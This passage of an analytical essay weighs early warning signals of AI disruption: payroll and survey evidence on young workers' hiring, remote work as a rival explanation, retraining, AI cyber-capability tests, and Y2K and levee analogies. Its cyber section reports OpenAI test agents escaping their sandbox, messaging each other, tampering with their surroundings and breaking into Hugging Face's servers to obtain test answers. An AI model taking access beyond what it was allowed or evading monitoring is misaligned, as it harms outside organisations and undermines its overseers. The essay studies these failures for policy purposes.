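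Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which is a reason to doubt that the exposed industries were simply in a slump. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed group, so someone watching only the totals would have seen little to worry about.

The 19% is not directly comparable with the figures in earlier headlines. Observer's *A.I. Takes Biggest Toll on White-Collar Workers in Their 20s* (2025) reported a relative decline of 13%, and a November version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 16%. Both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. On the simpler measure used for the 19%, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. It therefore grew by about 5.6 points a year before that date and 4.4 points a year afterwards. Rounding may account for much of the difference between these rates.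 The gap shows no sign of widening faster, although AI systems improved a great deal in that year.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to distinguish occupations in which people mostly hand whole tasks to AI from those in which they mostly use it as an aid. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but not in the second. This difference is better evidence for AI's involvement than the gap itself, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates, for example, would affect the two groups differently.

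### Weaknesses in the payroll evidence

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They tested several other explanations. The gap changed little when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, or when they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

The study largely compares graduate jobs with other jobs, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates halved this to 9 points, which was only marginally significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may be best at the formal knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying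 to measure. That is reasonable, but it means the data cannot separate an effect of AI from some other problem in graduate employment.

A return to normal after the pandemic is unlikely to fully explain the decline in exposed occupations since 2022. These occupations did unusually well in 2020, because much of their work could be done at home, and then lost ground. By November 2022, their position relative to other occupations was back at its 2018–2019 level. A return to normal should have ended by then, but their relative position kept falling for more than three years.

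The evidence is also weaker for the size of the effect than for its direction, because the gap may be smaller in the country as a whole than in the payroll data. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the most and least exposed groups differed by only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, and the true difference could plausibly have been zero. The payroll data showed a difference of 13.2 points over a comparable period. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, but show gaps in opposite directions in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the disagreement. The payroll sample also contains few very small firms, so it may miss some young people who found exposed jobs there.

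### Remote work as a rival explanation

Office jobs that AI could do can usually also be done from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to AI and their exposure to remote work. Any study that looks only at AI exposure may therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

Remote work could plausibly make employers avoid hiring beginners, who need more supervision than experienced staff and learn partly by sitting near them. Lambert and Schindler cite a study in which engineers received 18.3% more feedback when they worked near their colleagues.

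To separate the two explanations, they collected 243 million records of new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for 2017 to 2025. In simplified form, they estimated

junior share of hires = unit effect + period effect + a × remote exposure × post + b × AI exposure × post

where "post" is 1 from 2023 onwards and 0 before. A unit is either an occupation in one state or a broad group of occupations at one firm. Its effect removes lasting differences between units, and the period effect removes changes common to all of them. The table gives the change in the junior share, in percentage points, for one standard deviation more exposure.

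| | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, by state and occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI, by state and occupation | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work, by firm and occupation | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI, by firm and occupation | −1.59 | −0.45 |

Remote work and AI look almost equally harmful to beginners when each is analyzed separately. But when they are analyzed together, most of the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks by more than two-thirds. By 2025, the share of new hires who were senior rather than junior had risen about five percentage points more among financial analysts than among construction carpenters, who rarely work from home.

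Lambert and Schindler then looked at firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022. Those firms later turned away from inexperienced workers more than other firms with similar exposure did. Lambert and Schindler could not run the same test for AI because there was no equally good record of which firms had adopted it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with payroll data but got a different result. Adjusting for remote work only reduced their 18-point difference to 15 points. They also found slower growth in exposed occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. They attribute the disagreement to the data. Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and identified junior jobs by job title and the worker's history, whereas the payroll study used age.

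Other researchers also point to remote work. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment as Low-Hire, Low-Fire Job Market Continues*. Joshua Mask of Temple University found no consistent harm in AI-exposed occupations, according to the university's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026).

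The timing of the decline does not establish whether AI caused it. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in his newsletter Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming argues that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler, whose chart he uses, date the break to late 2022. Either date is early for AI to be the cause, since few firms could have reorganised around ChatGPT by then. But remote work spread in 2020 and 2021, so on its own it does not easily explain a gap that was still widening in 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have become less definite about when AI's effects began. In a follow-up published in February, they allowed that meaningful effects may have begun as late as 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026).

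Both explanations may be partly right. As Deming's title suggests, remote work may have made office tasks easier to automate by turning them into files and messages that anyone could handle from anywhere.

### Studies that find little change

If AI were shutting many graduates out of work, their unemployment should rise as each new class leaves college. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They examined graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, arguing that this might be the first summer when firms used AI enough for an effect to show.

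They found no unusual rise compared with the previous four summers, older graduates, or young people without a degree. They then added graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching. This raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence of a link with remote work.

This is the most recent evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't contradict the payroll study. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the young workers' losses, leaving their total employment only about 2% lower. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a restaurant counts as employed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York classified 42% of recent graduates as underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), but the share was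 also around 40% well before ChatGPT.

Researchers in Denmark can run a more direct test by linking surveys about AI use to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard used such linked data and found little effect on either pay or hours, as Lambert and Schindler report. These measures cover people who have jobs, so they would reveal little about applicants whom nobody hired. The data also end in late 2024, before most firms had tried AI agents.

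Humlum has since drawn attention to American firms that spend heavily on AI. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 companies in which entry-level employment at the biggest spenders grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted AI. This is evidence against the idea that every firm buying AI stops hiring beginners, but it is weaker evidence that AI creates junior jobs. A fast-growing company will probably buy more software and hire more people anyway, and it may take customers from competitors, who then hire fewer people.

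The Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution compared how quickly the mix of occupations in the US economy changed after the arrival of computers (dated to 1984), the internet (1996) and ChatGPT (2022). Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market — Yet* (2025) reports that 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the change did not look much different from that in the earlier periods. Much of it had begun in 2021, before ChatGPT's release.

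The comparison is good evidence against a sudden upheaval by mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about the next twenty years. Computers eventually changed most office work, yet hardly any of that change would have been visible 33 months after 1984. Changes among 22–25-year-olds would also barely show in the overall mix of occupations, because that group makes up less than a tenth of the payroll sample.

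The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young workers without degrees as well as for young graduates, who are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The institute concludes that AI is probably not behind the general weakness in the job market. That seems right, though AI could easily be having a smaller effect on some occupations at the same time.

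The earliest signs appeared in freelance work, where a client can stop placing orders at any time. Four months after ChatGPT appeared, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Another study it cites found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%. Freelance markets may show change earlier than payrolls, but they are a poor guide to how far it will spread, because most employers can't replace an employee as easily as a client can drop a freelancer.

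The evidence makes it plausible that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but quite unlikely that it had caused widespread job losses by the summer of 2026. The gap is probably an early signal of a larger disruption, but a weak one, because remote work or a decline in demand for graduates could have caused much of it.

### How long a survey takes to detect a change

Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the surveys. Suppose a government interviews 1,500 young people at a time, and 6% of them are unemployed. Chance affects who ends up in the sample, and the standard error of the result is

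√(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,500) = 0.61 percentage points

The difference between two such surveys contains the chance errors of both, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single survey, or 0.87 points. A change must be at least 1.96 times this, about 1.7 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

Unemployment would take 3.4 years to reach that threshold if it rose by 0.5 points a year, but about 7 months if it rose by 3 points a year. A faster disruption is therefore easier to detect, which seems to be evidence against the concern that fast change removes the warning.

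The problem arises after detection. Suppose a rise of five points would be a disruption, and the government needs three years to choose and carry out a response.

| | Rise of 0.5 points a year | Rise of 3 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the rise reaches 1.7 points | 3.4 years | 7 months |
| Time from then until it reaches 5 points | 6.6 years | 1.1 years |
| Time needed to decide and act | 3 years | 3 years |
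| Time to spare | +3.6 years | −1.9 years |

In the fast case, even a perfect survey that detected the change on the first day would leave the government only 1.7 of the three years it needs to respond. Better statistics help most at intermediate speeds. With this survey, the government can respond in time if unemployment rises by no more than 1.1 points a year. A perfect survey would raise that limit to about 1.7 points.

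The example assumes that each survey is a simple random sample and that the two samples are independent. The Current Population Survey meets neither assumption. It returns to the same households for several months, which makes changes easier to detect, but it also selects groups of nearby addresses, which usually makes changes harder to detect. Even under the example's assumptions, when the true rise is exactly at the 1.7-point threshold, the survey has only about an even chance of finding it significant. For an 80% chance, the rise must reach 2.4 points, which takes 4.9 years in the slow case and about ten months in the fast one.

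Seasonal changes can also look like a warning signal. Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. This exceeds the 1.7-point threshold, so anyone who compared April with July could raise a false alarm every year.

Estimates of AI's effect are small by this standard. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, estimate that unemployment rose by 0.55 percentage points among graduates in more exposed occupations. Each of the two surveys in the example would need more than 14,000 people to detect a change of that size at the 95% level. Dominski and Lee also note that the Current Population Survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. Graduates who have never had a job therefore have no occupation in the data, and the unemployment rate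 for programmers excludes people looking for their first programming job.

Payroll records avoid some of these problems because they cover millions of workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, now publishes a Canaries Dashboard. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the dashboard as a monthly update by age and AI exposure. Officials can now notice a change within a month or two, but they still need to work out its cause and decide how to respond.

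### Layoff notices and retraining

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires most US employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. Workers can start looking for a similar job in that time, but they can rarely learn a different one.

The Act also gives no warning of the change that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe. An employer that dismisses 500 people at one site has to notify them, their local government and the state, but an employer that leaves 500 graduate posts unfilled does not have to notify anyone. The graduates who would have got those jobs will never know that they were affected.

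In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off and how many posts they had left unfilled because of AI. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of that year. New York State has a narrower rule. Since March 2025, its layoff notice form has included a question about whether automation was a reason.

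Counting unfilled posts would fix the main weakness of the WARN Act, but the figures would depend on what employers chose to attribute to AI. Managers may prefer to attribute cuts to new technology when the real reason was poor sales. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. Other firms may not report AI's role because they want to avoid bad publicity. Economists with millions of payroll records can't yet say how much of the gap AI caused, so employers' answers on a form are unlikely to settle the question. The reports would still help show where to look.

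Retraining takes much longer than 60 days. Some courses last a few months, but an American community college degree normally takes two years of full-time study. A college may also need a year or more to design a new course and find teachers.

The benefits also arrive slowly. Card, Kluve and Weber's *What Works?* (2018) combined more than 200 studies of employment programmes and found that average effects were close to zero in the short run but became more positive two to three years after people finished. Programmes that taught skills had larger average gains than those that mainly helped people search for work. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) followed displaced workers in Washington State and estimated that a year of community college raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. These gains are worthwhile, but often smaller than the earnings an experienced worker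 loses with a long-held job.

The gains from retraining may also fade. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman studied a federal programme for Americans who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who did not, but the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. If AI changes occupations faster than trade did, new skills may lose their value sooner, leaving trainees less time to recover the cost of a course.

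The Centre for Future Generations' *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* argues that governments should not wait for national statistics, which tend to lag behind changes inside firms. The centre wants the European Union to test its benefits and training systems against a scenario in which half of all knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years. This scenario is far more extreme than anything in the employment data so far, but a test would cost little compared with a retraining programme and would be useful even if the alarm proved false. It could also examine the centre's question of what would happen if finance, administration and professional services all shed workers at once. Past evaluations can't answer that question because the people in them were mostly looking for work while other industries were hiring.

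## Early signals in AI cyber capability

Employment figures show the effects of AI only after firms have started using it. In computer security, testers were measuring what AI models could do months before anyone disclosed a serious accident involving them, and they published most of the results. An observer can therefore date each warning and work out how much notice it gave.

One early warning came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported an attack in which hackers had used its model Claude to spy on organisations. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells cyber services, describes the attack as the first large espionage campaign "conducted almost entirely by AI".

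### What the tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. Like METR, it estimates the length of task that a model can complete, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends.

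Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, which is 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. By the following spring, Mythos Preview was completing all six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, on every attempt. Six tasks is a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model for cyber work, so the real jump was probably smaller than this comparison suggests. Even so, someone who extended either trend from September 2025 would have expected this ability much later than it arrived.

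AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. In Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, AISI says that two years earlier the best models could barely do beginners' tasks.

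The testers then had trouble keeping up. Their next hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time they used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the ability a range is meant to measure will double before a range like this is finished.

OpenAI rates its own models for cyber risk. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High", the first model it had treated that way at launch, and called this a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the next level up, and in September it confirmed that Astra had.

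### The July intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

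Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports no effect on OpenAI's customer data or products. The agents had been trying to get answers to the test. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

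The July damage was probably too limited to count as a disruption, but it was the kind of small harm that could come before larger ones. The table gives the time from each signal to 11 July, when the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

| Date | Signal | Who could see it | Time before 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic's report on AI-run espionage | Everyone | About 8 months |
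| November 2025 | AISI's doubling estimate of 8 months | AISI, then everyone | Up to 8 months |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI's first "High" rating at a launch | Everyone | 5 months |
| February 2026 | AISI's doubling estimate of 4.7 months | AISI; everyone from May | 5 months; 2 for the public |
| April 2026 | First completed attack on a simulated network | Everyone | 3 months |
| Late May 2026 | Agents on the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI | About 6 weeks |
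| 27 June 2026 | Security alert about the agents | OpenAI's on-call staff | 14 days |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's statement that Astra might be "Critical" | Everyone | None: 27 days after |

The public signals were evidence that an incident like this was more likely, but they did not show where or when it would happen. All the signals that pointed to particular agents in a particular test were inside OpenAI, where Hugging Face could not have seen them.

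The intrusion may not have been the first. Anadolu Agency reported on 30 July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during faulty tests going back to April, and Axios reports that Meta disclosed a breach too. If warning time is counted to April, the February signals gave about two months' warning and the first completed network attack gave almost none. All these breaches happened while companies were testing their models before release, which shows that measuring a capability can cause the harm it is meant to warn about.

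### Whether OpenAI had enough time

A team at OpenAI noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, and the on-call staff let the test continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, the security team opened an incident, repaired the service and let testing resume. The people leading that response did not know what the first team had seen in May.

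OpenAI could have acted much faster. When another alert came on 19 July, it began stopping the test runs the same day. If it had responded that quickly on 27 June, it would have needed only about a day of the two weeks of warning it had. The speed of AI progress had little to do with this missed warning.

The alert looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Many security alerts turn out to be harmless, and Axios does not report how many OpenAI's tool produced that month. If the on-call staff had stopped the tests for every alert like this one, they might have stopped them every week. But the May observation came from a separate source, and the two together should have counted for much more than either alone. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

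When OpenAI reviewed its records after the intrusion, it found another signal that nobody had looked for. During an earlier training run, agents had increasingly probed and tampered with their surroundings, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. CyberScoop reports that the company regards the incident as a failure of alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) as much as of security.

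Most of this comes from OpenAI. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings of May and June.

### The adaptation buffer

Outsiders usually get a dangerous capability some time after its developer does. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

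Toner points out that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. She compares this with a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land could find enough in the soil. Inspectors would have to search ever more people and would catch fewer of the dangerous ones. Toner therefore thinks governments cannot permanently keep a given ability from criminals, and should use the time before criminals get it to strengthen defences.

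Developers can lengthen the buffer by waiting longer to release freely available versions, or testers can lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous ability before it arrives, so that preparation starts earlier. Even then, Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together.

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gives an estimate of the buffer's length. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June. It did about as well as a closed model from February on standalone cyber tasks, but only matched one from the previous November on cyber ranges. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has few of them.

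Later estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) quotes 4 to 6 months. Mythos Preview, for example, appeared in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes a test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser component, and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the buffer for this one skill had lasted four months.

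Open models still lag behind closed ones, though the lag has shortened. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in alarming people about open ones, and other tests show a wider gap. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment in July, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

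People had no buffer before the July intrusion, because the model mainly responsible had never been available outside OpenAI. Delaying a model's release protects people from its other users, but not from accidents at the company that built it.

### Patching against the clock

Most defence against hacking consists of installing updates, or patches, that fix known flaws. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers were already exploiting. About 8% were still unfixed after a year. If organisations fixed a constant share of the remaining flaws each day in between, about a third were unfixed after four months and a fifth after seven.

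A buffer of 4 to 7 months is therefore long enough for a typical organisation to patch most of the serious flaws it knows about when the buffer begins, but new flaws keep appearing. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that attackers took an average of five days to exploit a flaw in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. Defenders who take 55 days to close half of their flaws were already slower than attackers before AI became a factor.

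These figures predate the 2026 models, and attackers have probably become faster since. Human Events' *EU hit by cyber attack after FBI warning* quotes an FBI advisory on ARTEX, a freely available program that uses language models to automate attacks. According to the advisory, some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws "within hours, not days".

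So the buffer is best used to make every later response faster, such as by automating updates and disconnecting systems that don't need to be on the internet. Some of this takes days, but replacing an old system that nobody can patch may take a hospital or a ministry two years. In that case, all they can do within the buffer is switch the system off.

### Attacks on governments

Attacks tested government defences in the autumn. The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October and shut down several applications, most of which were working again by 19 November. In late November an attack forced some services of Britain's welfare and pensions department offline. Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export permit system on 25 November and restored the system three days later. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026)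 reports all three. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that Czechia and the United States also took government systems offline around that time, but does not attribute those two cases to AI.

According to the FBI advisory, attackers also used ARTEX to steal personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Attackers had been using the program since at least August.

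Toner worried that a new technique might suddenly make models that are already widespread much better at hacking. ARTEX looks like an example. If so, watching for the next open-weight model would have been the wrong way to estimate when the buffer would end, because people could improve their attacks without a better model.

The governments had warning signals. Eleven months had passed since Anthropic's espionage report, which was enough time to put basic defences in place, and Canadian officials said that many of the techniques and flaws were well known. Infokava's *AI-enabled hackers hit Canada's government networks, breaching export permit system* reports that Canada identified two critical software flaws on 21 October, 35 days before the foreign ministry found its breach, and began patching them. No official has linked the flaws to the breach, but closing half of such flaws typically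 takes longer than 35 days. Slow routine work seems the most likely weakness, although there is a real shortage of time for the systems that need replacing.

### What companies and governments did with the time

Companies relied mostly on controlling access. In August OpenAI split Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders, into two levels. The upper level gets a special model that answered 95% of advanced cyber requests in testing, while the lower level's model answered only 2%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). So only the upper level has much of a head start on advanced work. For everyone else, OpenAI trained Astra to resist people who try to talk it out of its restrictions. In the company's tests, it refuses 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Some still get through, which is one reason OpenAI also monitors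 accounts.

After the intrusion, OpenAI delayed its largest training runs and paused training for its upcoming releases for two weeks in August. It calls the incident a "warning shot". The pauses, the two levels of Daybreak and the stricter isolation of test systems all came after July, although most of the public signals had come months before. The intrusion worked as a trigger event. Specialists learned rather little from it that AISI's tests had not already shown, but it led OpenAI to stop work that it had been unwilling to stop before.

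Legislation was slower. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, took effect on 1 January 2026, before the July intrusion. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines under them until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the intrusion. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. That one-year delay is longer than any current estimate of the buffer. Even if a legislature passed a law with that delay on the day a new ability appeared, open models would probably have the ability before the law applied. Laws can still help if they require companies in advance to respond to new abilities as they appear.

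In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda in 2027. The NCSC expects open models to be reaching Astra's level in cyber work by then.

### Whether the tests overstate the danger

A simulated network is an easier target than a company with people watching it. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security staff, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The NCSC says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

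Scores on older tests can also overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on one benchmark for exploiting flaws but 39% on a version built from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older flaws may have been in the models' training data, or the new ones may be harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by a security company working with OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems. Its predecessor solved 34, and neither solved any at the hardest level.

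Other features of the tests lower the results. AISI limits how much text a model can process in its standard tasks, and it considers the Zero Energy results a minimum. The NCSC thinks the simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones, and that it is possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help. An attacker could also afford many failures, since the newer Astra model's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

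In the July intrusion, AI agents got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a real company with its own defences, without a human directing them there. This shows that the ability is not confined to simulations, but how reliably agents can do this is still unclear. Hundreds of agents worked together for days with reduced safeguards, on far more computing power than most criminals could pay for, so this one success is weak evidence of what a single agent could do against a bank.

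The autumn attacks have the opposite weakness as evidence. People with hostile aims carried them out against defended targets, but officials have published little about how much of the work AI did, and hackers broke into government systems long before language models existed. Nobody has published a count of failed attacks. Without one, a rise in reported breaches could mean AI makes each attack more likely to succeed, or only that it lets attackers try many more targets.

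## How adaptation can hide or remove a signal

Companies rarely announce the cyberattacks they block, so better defences can make a growing threat look constant. This loss of evidence is the second meaning of the claim that fast adaptation removes warning signals.

### The Year 2000 problem

From the 1960s, programmers commonly saved storage by writing years with two digits. A computer could then mistake 2000 for 1900 and miscalculate an age, a debt or an expiry date. Signs of the problem appeared years ahead. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) recounts that in 1992 an infant class in Winona, in the United States, invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join because she was born in "88". In a British survey in May 1995, 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with only 15% of senior managers, who controlled the money.

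Organisations eventually spent heavily on Y2K repairs. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) puts American spending at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas says the evidence for them is poor. The blackouts and bank failures many people had feared did not happen, and opinion turned against the warnings. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), Quiggin looked at 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K. More than 100 referred either to an unfounded scare or to the boom in equipment sales.

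Some systems did fail. Software in nine British hospitals got pregnant women's dates of birth wrong, and more than 150 women received false results from screening for Down's syndrome. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Thomas also lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries. That sounds far worse than what the Senate committee recorded, which was minor faults in non-safety systems at seven nuclear plants.

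Nobody knows the full number of failures. The committee could not verify the incidents on its list, and it noted that companies had no incentive to report a fault they had already fixed. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, although news services had found many there. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

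### The countries that spent little

Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the danger before 2000, argues that most of the money spent on the Y2K problem was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians worked only on critical systems. Eastern European countries did almost nothing. Neither Italy nor Eastern Europe suffered serious failures. He concludes that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke, a strategy known as "fix on failure".

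Defenders of the spending reply that these countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries relying on old mainframes should have had more trouble. A better reply is that late starters used tools that others had paid for. Thomas reports that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and eventually fell to a few cents. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait for the cheap tools too. One country could have waited, but if every country had, nobody would have developed the tools.

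Italy is also a poor example of doing nothing, because in 1999 it spent about $97 per telephone line (a rough substitute for the number of computers), about half the American figure of $195. The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, because the Americans started earlier.

The Y2K warning was most clearly wrong about chips built into machinery. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. By the end of 1999, analysts using test results expected a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

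The research firm IDC took a middle position. Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that IDC blamed hype for $70 billion, or 22%, of the $320 billion it thought the world had spent on Y2K. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission rejected this estimate because it drew on countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which were less dependent on technology.

Both main witnesses have a stake in the answer. Thomas, for example, led Deloitte's international work on the Y2K problem. The warning was probably right about billing and payment systems and badly exaggerated about machinery. It is now very hard to establish how much money was wasted, because governments hardly tried to find out. Quiggin notes that Australia reviewed an estimated A$12 billion of spending in a 17-page report.

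Testing unrepaired systems before the deadline preserves evidence that the repairs would otherwise remove. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. If governments had run such tests on a random sample of unrepaired systems and published the results, they could have estimated how much harm the repairs prevented. Supporters of the Montreal Protocol didn't need such a test because the ozone hole had already shown the damage.

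### Levees and missing small floods

A town that floods every few years has regular reminders to keep valuable things upstairs. If engineers build a levee, the small floods stop, and people may build more houses on land that a very large flood could still reach. Researchers call this the levee effect and trace it to the geographer Gilbert White, who in the 1940s studied how Americans adjusted to floods.

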